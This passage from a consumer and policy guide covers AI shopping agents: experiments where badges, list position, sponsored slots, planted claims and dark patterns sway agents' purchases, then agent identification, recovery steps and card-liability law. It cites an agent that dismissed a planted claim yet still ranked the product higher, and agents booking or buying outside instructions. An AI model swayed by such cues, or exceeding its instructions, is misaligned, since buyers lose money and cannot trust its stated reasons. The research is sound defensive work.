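Sellers have long tried to influence shoppers and search engines. When an agent does the shopping, the buyer may see only its final recommendation and not the page it relied on. A seller can also test hundreds of descriptions on the model the agent uses before publishing one. Sellers don't need hidden instructions to influence an agent, since it may respond to an ordinary badge or a favourable position on the page.

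Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a simulated shop that displayed eight products in two rows. They randomly changed the products' positions, badges, prices and ratings, then recorded what three models bought. The table shows the effect of each change on a product that a model would otherwise choose 10% of the time:

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
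|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

These figures come from a standard model of choice. Each product j has a score U(j), which adds up the effects of its features, and the probability that the agent buys it is

P(j) = exp(U(j)) / Σ exp(U(k))

where the sum covers all eight products. A badge that adds β to the score multiplies the product's odds by exp(β). For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" badge had a β of 1.060, which multiplies the odds by 2.89. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, so the new odds are 2.89 to 9, or 24.3%. The researchers also estimated the effect of price, so they could express the badge's value in money. With the badge, a seller could charge 92% more and be just as likely to make the sale.

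A product's position on the page also affected the models' choices. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner. GPT-4.1 chose products in the left-hand column more often. Telling the models to ignore position didn't reduce the effect much.

Allouah and colleagues then had another model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. The product's average share of purchases rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model. Most rewrites had no statistically clear effect, but the most successful one raised the share by 23.6 points.

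Those models are more than a year old, but newer ones are still vulnerable. In the simulated shop of *CAVEAT* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort bought the best product every time without sponsored placement, but only 63.3% of the time with it. One inferior product went from no purchases in 60 attempts to 48 when it moved into a sponsored slot. This is compatible with the earlier finding that a sponsored label makes models less likely to choose a product, because the advertiser also gets a better position, which can have a larger effect than the label.

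*CAVEAT* also tested drip pricing, in which a shop reveals some of the cost only late in the purchase. When this was the only manipulation, the rate of best purchases fell to 83.3%. GPT-5.6 Terra, also at low effort, bought the drip-priced product in 35 of 60 attempts when a better one was available.

More reasoning may reduce some of these effects. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 sessions by five models with data on human shoppers. The agents inspected more products than people did. They were less likely to inspect low-ranked products, but this effect was weaker than in people. Rank influenced their final choice mainly at lower reasoning effort, so an account holder who can choose the effort setting should use a higher one for expensive purchases.

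The wording of a listing can also raise the price at which a model will choose a product. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, gave models two matched products and added a sentence to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. A claim that more than 10,000 customers had chosen the product offset a price increase of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 1.8% for the Claude Sonnet model they tested. An expert's recommendation offset increases of 19.8% and 1.6%, respectively. A warning that few were left offset an increase of 2% or less for every model whose results they compared.

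An agent can recognise a manipulative claim and still rank the product higher. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) reproduces an answer in which Claude Opus 4.8 said a planted safety claim was probably fabricated and that it would disregard it. The product still rose from fifth place to second. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a reason to check the ranking even when the agent's explanation sounds sceptical.

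Researchers disagree about whether agents are easier to manipulate than people. They have tested both on dark patterns, which are page designs that push visitors into choices they didn't intend. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), these designs worked on agents more than 70% of the time and on people 31% to 33% of the time. They also worked better on larger models and on those that reasoned more. In *SusBench* (2025), people avoided 67.5% of dark patterns and the five agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%. People fell for about a third of the designs in both studies, but the results for agents differed, which may be due to the choice of pages and tasks.

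All these experiments measure choices under controlled conditions. They are strong evidence that presentation can change what an agent buys, but they don't show how much money real customers lose.

### How services identify agents

Signed requests, which Visa's agent programme uses, help a shop tell customers' agents from hostile bots. The company that runs the agent publishes a public key and keeps the matching private key secret. The agent signs each request, including the site's address and the time, with the private key. The shop checks the signature with the public key and rejects old or repeated requests.

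Services can combine this with other checks:

| Check | What it shows | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Signed request | The request came from software with access to the company's private key | Who is instructing the agent, or whether they wanted this action |
| Registered agent identity | A card network or other registry has accepted the agent | Whether a thief is using it |
| Behaviour check | The activity fits, or doesn't fit, what the service expects | Why the activity is unusual, or whether normal-looking activity is honest |
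| Fresh login | Someone can use the account holder's passkey, password or login code now | Whether that person is the account holder or understands the change |

A genuine agent may act for a thief. If a thief breaks into someone's assistant and orders a phone, the shop receives a correctly signed request from a registered agent. A token that identifies both the agent and the user doesn't reveal the fraud, because it identifies the victim as the user.

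Behaviour checks might catch a thief, for example if a purchase is going to a new address. But theft is rare, so the checks can flag far more honest customers than thieves. Suppose a thief is behind 1 in 1,000 agent sessions, and a check flags 90% of thieves and 1% of honest customers. In a million sessions, it flags 900 thieves and 9,990 honest customers, so about 92% of the flags are wrong. Asking for a fresh login after a flag therefore makes more sense than locking the account.

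Services should also require a fresh login for changes that would help a thief keep control of the account or take money from it, such as a new password, recovery address or payee. The login must be one the agent can't complete alone, such as a passkey that needs the account holder's fingerprint.

### Objections to mandatory identification

Requiring agents to identify themselves could reduce users' privacy. Someone who now browses a shop without logging in might have to reveal which assistant they use, or even who they are. If the agent presents the same personal identifier everywhere, shops could combine their records of what that person looked at.

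Sellers who know which model is visiting could also manipulate it more easily, because they can choose the wording that works best on that model. In the experiment by Buecheler and colleagues, an expert's recommendation carried about 12 times as much weight with GPT-4o as with Claude Sonnet.

Identification could harm competition if a service used it to exclude its rivals. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity raises this problem because Amazon has its own AI shopping tools. A registry may also favour large companies if registration is expensive or the rules are vague. Someone who runs an open-source agent on their own computer might have no company to register it.

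The objections are strongest for browsing, where a thief can do little harm. A site can limit the number of requests without knowing who sends them. Privacy Pass, a published internet standard, lets a trusted issuer give a program tokens that a site can verify but can't link to a person. For payments and changes to an account, the service already needs to know whose account it is, so identifying the agent as well reveals less. A reasonable compromise would be to require agents to identify themselves only for those actions, and to let any agent register if it meets published security rules.

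### Protecting the conference trip

A thief who copied the email token for the conference trip could write to anyone in the account holder's name, because the assistant, not Google, enforces the limit of one message to the organiser. If the thief logs in to the assistant instead, the limit still applies, but they may be able to switch it off in the settings. The assistant should therefore require users to log in again before they can loosen its limits.

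The account holder can also check whether a hotel's presentation influenced the agent. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, asked 12 mostly older models to choose among five invented hotels. A top guest rating raised a hotel's chance of selection by 31.6 percentage points, and an environmental certificate by 11.6. First place in the list was worth about $12 a night on average for a two-night stay, and far more with one model. The models' stated reasons didn't include list position, so asking the agent to explain its choice may not reveal this influence.

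A better check is to have the agent list every suitable hotel with its price, including taxes and fees. The account holder can then paste the list in reverse order into a new conversation and ask for a recommendation again. If the agent now recommends a different hotel, the account holder should compare the two personally before approving the $420 booking.

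## Undoing the damage and deciding who bears the loss

An account holder who finds that an agent has booked the wrong room or emailed the wrong person should stop the agent, close its access, repair what they can and then settle who pays. Closing access comes before repairs because an agent that still has access can repeat the mistake. But some repairs have short deadlines. The flight for the conference trip has free cancellation for only 24 hours, so the account holder should cancel a wrong ticket as soon as the agent has stopped and inspect the account afterwards.

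### The recovery procedure

It is best to work from a device the agent has never controlled.

1. Stop the agent and switch off its scheduled tasks. If it runs on the account holder's own computer, quit the program or disconnect the computer from the internet. Freeze any virtual card it can use. Keep the conversation, which may be the only record of the instructions.
2. Revoke its tokens and end its sessions. Do this in the settings of each service, because disconnecting a service inside the assistant may delete only the assistant's copy of the token.
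3. Look for anything it left behind that would keep working without it.
4. Reverse what can be reversed, starting with whatever has a deadline. An order is easiest to cancel before dispatch, and Gmail keeps deleted messages for 30 days.
5. Tell the people affected. Someone who received a private document by mistake needs a request to delete it, and guests need to know that a meeting hasn't moved. An organisation in the UK or EU may have to report a leak of personal data to the regulator within 72 hours.
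6. Dispute the charges, first with the seller and then in writing with the card issuer. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* also recommends taking screenshots of all the transactions.

If a thief may have used the agent, the account holder should secure their login to the agent before step 2. Otherwise the thief can reconnect each service as soon as the account holder disconnects it.

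For step 3, these are the places to check:

| Place | What may remain |
|---|---|
| Mailbox | Forwarding rules, filters that hide or delete messages, scheduled messages, other people with access |
| Account security | Unfamiliar devices, recovery addresses, phone numbers, passkeys |
| Calendar | Sharing with outsiders, invitations to guests |
| Shops and banks | Subscriptions, delivery addresses, saved payees, future payments |
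| The assistant | Scheduled tasks, saved memories, connectors to other services |

### Why a new password may not end the agent's access

Changing a Google password, which many people would do first, ends only some of an agent's access. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* explains that the change revokes tokens for "certain products". Apps that use mail scopes lose access until the user signs in again. Applications built on Apps Script, Google's tool for automating its own services, are exempt.

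A refresh token that covers only the calendar remains valid afterwards, so the app keeps its access. Nylas, a company that connects apps to mailboxes and calendars, calls this known Google behaviour in its help page *Why do Google accounts with `calendar` scopes aren't turning invalid*.

When Google announced the policy in 2016, Winser and Chun wrote that an app whose token had several scopes would lose its access if even one of them was for mail. Apps from Google's marketplace for businesses were exempt.

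Suppose the agent for the conference trip holds one token for email and another for the calendar. Changing the password should end its access to email, but it could still add calendar events. To stop that, the account holder has to remove the agent from the Google account's list of connected apps. Even then, some services may accept an existing access token until it expires, so it is worth checking the account again the next day.

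### What a record has to contain

To find out what went wrong, someone has to compare what the account holder asked for with what the agent did. An ordinary booking history holds little of this. The table uses a case in which the agent books a room for the week after the conference:

| What the record needs | Example | In an ordinary booking history? |
|---|---|---|
| The request | "Book a room for the conference, 12–14 May" | No |
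| The agent's reading of it | Two nights from 19 May | No |
| Any approval, with the text shown and the time | None | No |
| The call the agent made | Reserve 19–21 May, non-refundable, $400 | Only the resulting booking |
| Who acted | The travel assistant, for the account holder | Usually just the account holder's name |
| The outcome | Booking number and charge | Yes |

With all six entries, an investigator can find the step where the dates changed. Here the agent misread the request. If it had read the dates correctly but put the wrong ones in the call, the mistake would have been in filling in the form. If the call had also been right, the fault would lie with the hotel's system. If an approval prompt contained the wrong dates, the account holder had a chance to catch them.

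*Authorization Evidence and Audit Trail for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard format for part of this record. When an authorisation server shows someone a request to approve an action, it would save the exact text, the person's response and the time of that response. It would sign these details and put them in the access token. The service that receives the token should log the operation and whether it succeeded.

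The format also has a field for how much the software interpreted the request. "Transfer $100 to account X" requires no interpretation, "buy cheap headphones" requires a medium amount because the software has to decide what counts as cheap, and "plan my trip to Tokyo" requires a lot. Another field refers to the agent's original proposal, so an investigator can compare it with what the person approved.

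The signature proves that the server recorded an approval, but not that the person gave one. The draft says a dishonest or hacked server could invent the record, and suggests adding a signature from the user's side. The format also allows "implicit consent" as a kind of response, which would be weak evidence in a dispute. The draft expires on 25 December 2026 unless someone updates it.

If the agent passes the booking to a sub-agent, the record has to go with it. In a related framework, Liu and colleagues recommend copying the original approval into the sub-agent's token when the sub-agent receives only part of the first agent's authority. Both the first agent and the authorisation server would sign the handover.

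Most account holders can't get such a record today, but they can save their request, the agent's plan, any approval prompts, the log of tool calls and the seller's confirmation. They should do this before they close the assistant account, because the seller won't have most of it.

### Three kinds of unwanted charge

The law treats a charge differently depending on how it came about:

- Nobody authorised it. A thief copied the card number and booked a room.
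- The agent went outside its instructions. The account holder asked it to find a shirt but not to buy one, and it placed the order.
- The agent made a poor choice within its instructions. Asked for a hotel under $450, it picked one beside a building site.

In the United States, card customers have strong protection against the first kind and very little against the third, unless the seller misdescribed the product. People are most likely to disagree about the second. According to Kiplinger, banks treat such a purchase as authorised because the customer authorised the agent.

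### US rules for credit and debit cards

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes the card rules with official comments. For credit cards, the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* defines unauthorised use as use by someone without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" that brings the cardholder no benefit. For debit cards, the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* refers only to actual authority. The debit limits in the table come from *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

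| | Credit card | Debit card |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger uses the card | The customer pays at most $50, or nothing if the stranger used only the card details online | At most $50 if the customer reports the loss or theft within two business days of learning of it, and up to $500 after that |
| Someone with permission to use the card exceeds it | The customer pays, until they tell the issuer to stop accepting that person's charges | The same |
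| The seller doesn't deliver what it agreed to | The customer can dispute a billing error and may be able to raise the claim against the issuer | These rules give no matching right, though the card network's own rules may help |

A debit customer who doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement can also lose money to later transfers that a prompt report would have prevented.

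The second row is the closest match for an agent that disobeys. The official comments give the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority the customer gave them. The customer is liable for the whole charge in that case, so the $50 limit doesn't apply. Promptly telling the bank that the agent may no longer use the card won't undo the first purchase, but it should protect the customer if the agent makes another.

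The comparison with a family member is imperfect because the debit rules define a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. A bank could argue that the customer made the payment with a piece of software, or that the customer gave the card to the company that runs the agent. Either way, the customer would probably bear the loss. Prompt injection is harder to classify. The rules protect a customer whose card someone obtained by fraud, but an attacker who hijacks an agent may control the software that can use the card without ever obtaining the card itself.

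The CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* gives credit card customers 60 days from the first statement containing a charge to dispute it as a billing error in writing. The issuer must acknowledge the notice within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. Until then, the customer can withhold the disputed amount, and the issuer can't report it as overdue. Goods that differ from the order count as an error, but complaints about the quality of something the customer accepted do not.

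A credit card customer who has a claim against the seller can also raise it with the card issuer. They must first have tried to resolve it with the seller, the purchase must exceed $50, and it must normally have taken place in their home state or within 100 miles of their address. State law decides where an online purchase took place. The claim must be valid against the seller, so this right doesn't help a customer whose agent ordered the wrong thing if the seller delivered what was ordered.

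### Contracts that software makes

A buyer can't escape a contract just because software made it. The federal U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* recognises contracts made by "electronic agents" as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 states have adopted, goes further. In the West Virginia Legislature's version, *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction* allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did.

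Whether an agent's action legally counts as the buyer's own depends on the authority the buyer gave it. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, distinguishes express authority, such as an instruction to buy two concert tickets for Saturday at up to $400 each, from implied authority to fill in the details of a task such as a regular grocery order. The firm noted in October 2025 that courts had not yet applied these principles to autonomous AI.

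The same model law lets people cancel some mistaken transactions. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) argues that this rule allows customers to reverse an agent's errors, and that companies can't remove that right in their contracts. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* applies the rule to shopping agents that give the user no chance to prevent or correct an error.

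West Virginia's version of the rule covers only an error that an individual makes "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". If the shopping agent belongs to the company that runs it, an account holder who mistypes a date may be covered. If the agent is the account holder's own, the "electronic agent of another person" is the hotel's website, and software made the error rather than an individual, so the rule may not apply. Even on the broader reading, the customer must report the error promptly and must not have had an opportunity to correct it. A confirmation prompt with the full details could therefore reduce errors but also weaken the customer's case.

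### UK and EU rules

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a customer has authorised a payment only if they consented to it in the way they agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer usually bears no more than £35 of the loss, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The EU's second Payment Services Directive has similar rules and a limit of €50.

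Under either set of rules, a bank's record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer consented. This helps a customer whose agent paid without asking, but the bank may reply that the customer consented by setting up the agent, or was grossly negligent in giving it their login. The bank's position is much stronger if the customer approved the payment in their banking app. That approval covers the payee and the amount, and both would be correct even if the agent had booked a room for the wrong week.

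UK and EU customers can also cancel most online purchases of goods within 14 days of delivery, whether a person or an agent chose them. An agent that buys the wrong kettle is therefore a smaller problem there than in the United States, which has no general federal right to return online purchases. The right is little help with travel because it doesn't cover air tickets or hotel rooms for specific dates.

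In the UK, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 also makes credit card companies share the seller's liability for purchases costing more than £100 and up to £30,000. This applies only if the seller broke the contract or misrepresented what it sold, so it doesn't cover an agent's mistake.

### What Google's payment records leave open

Better records would make some of these disputes easier to settle. In *An AI agent spent your money* (Stuff, August 2026), Aashis Luitel of the University of the Cumberlands argues that the shop, the agent's provider and the payment company could each have an accurate record of an unwanted shirt purchase, but nothing would link the charge to the agent's task.

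Task limits that each company checks before acting would not be enough to close this gap. Luitel also calls for a verifiable link between the account, the agent and the task, a reference that connects the companies' records, and a way to detect later changes to those records.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) meets some of these requirements, but Luitel points out that it "does not decide who bears the loss". It also doesn't specify how long companies must keep the evidence or how anyone can retrieve it.

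Fortune's headline for the same article is too strong in calling Google's records "no help" with an unapproved purchase. A signed mandate that forbids buying would be good evidence for the customer, though someone else would have to decide what follows from it.

The closest answer is Verifiable Intent, a system from Mastercard and Google. Mastercard describes it as a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorised, which would give everyone "facts — not guesswork" in a dispute. This addresses the missing link between the user's instruction and the charge, but it doesn't decide who bears the loss.

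Lawmakers have only begun to address the problem. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, to identify or develop standards for verifying what authority a user has given an agent. Luitel notes that the bill wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across companies. NIST's own project starts with agents that work inside one organisation, so it won't initially cover someone's AI assistant booking a room on a hotel's website.

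### Agent makers' terms and the American Express guarantee

Companies that offer shopping agents use contract terms to disclaim responsibility for transactions between users and sellers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Forum adds that a court might refuse to enforce terms that place all the responsibility on the user if it found them unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. Before using an agent for purchases, the account holder should check whether its terms limit the company's liability or require arbitration instead of a lawsuit.

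In April, American Express announced purchase protection that covers some losses from mistaken purchases by registered agents (Fortune, 2026). The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* limit the protection to US credit cards. The agent must use the company's developer kit and send the company a purchase request that the customer has authenticated. The protection applies only if the purchase differs from that request, and the customer must first try to return the purchase, where possible.

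The guarantee would cover the full charge and other reasonable costs resulting directly from the error. American Express may reject claims that depend on a subjective request, such as one for the "best" hotel. The guarantee would therefore mostly cover purchases outside the user's instructions, for which card law offers the least certain protection.

Kiplinger wrote in November that no credit card provider other than American Express covers incorrect purchases by AI. But the American Express page described the protection as a future benefit, with full terms to follow. Cardholders should confirm that the protection has started and that their agent is registered.

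### A $400 room in the wrong week

Suppose the agent for the conference trip had booked, without asking, a non-refundable room for $400 for 19–21 May instead of 12–14 May. The request contained the right dates. The virtual card allowed the charge because the hotel was on its list and the price was below $450.

| Party | Likely position | What no court has settled |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel | It received a valid booking, kept the room free and displayed its terms | Whether displaying the terms to an agent counts as telling the customer |
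| Card issuer | The customer gave the agent the card, so the charge is authorised | Whether the rules about a person who exceeds their authority apply to software |
| Agent's maker | Its terms make the user responsible for purchases | Whether those terms are enforceable when the agent disobeyed a clear instruction |
| Account holder | They authorised a room for the conference and never agreed to this one | Whether the agent's mistake lets them cancel the contract |

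Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* raises the question about the hotel's terms. It also predicts more such disputes, which shops will find hard to contest, so the hotel may be without the money while the issuer investigates.

In the United States, the account holder could report a billing error, arguing that they never accepted the room. The hotel would answer that the agent accepted it for them, and whether an agent can do that would depend on state law. The account holder's case would be weaker if they had approved a prompt that contained the wrong dates. It would be much stronger if the agent had submitted the right dates and the hotel's system had changed them, because the hotel would then have failed to provide what it agreed to.

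Under the American Express protection, the result depends on the dates in the authenticated request. If it specified 12–14 May, the booking deviates from it, and a claim should succeed if the agent and the card qualify. If the agent wrote 19–21 May into the request and the account holder authenticated it without noticing, the purchase matches the request and the claim would probably fail. In the UK, the account holder could argue that they never consented to the payment, but the 14-day right to cancel and section 75 wouldn't help.

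With an ordinary US card, the account holder will probably lose the $400 unless the hotel or the agent's maker agrees to help. The best first step is to ask the hotel to move the booking to the right week. That costs the hotel less than a refund, especially if it can still sell the original nights. The account holder can then ask the agent's maker for compensation, and should send the card issuer a written dispute within the 60 days even if those conversations are still going on. Few people will hire a lawyer over $400, so the first court decisions may well involve much larger purchases.
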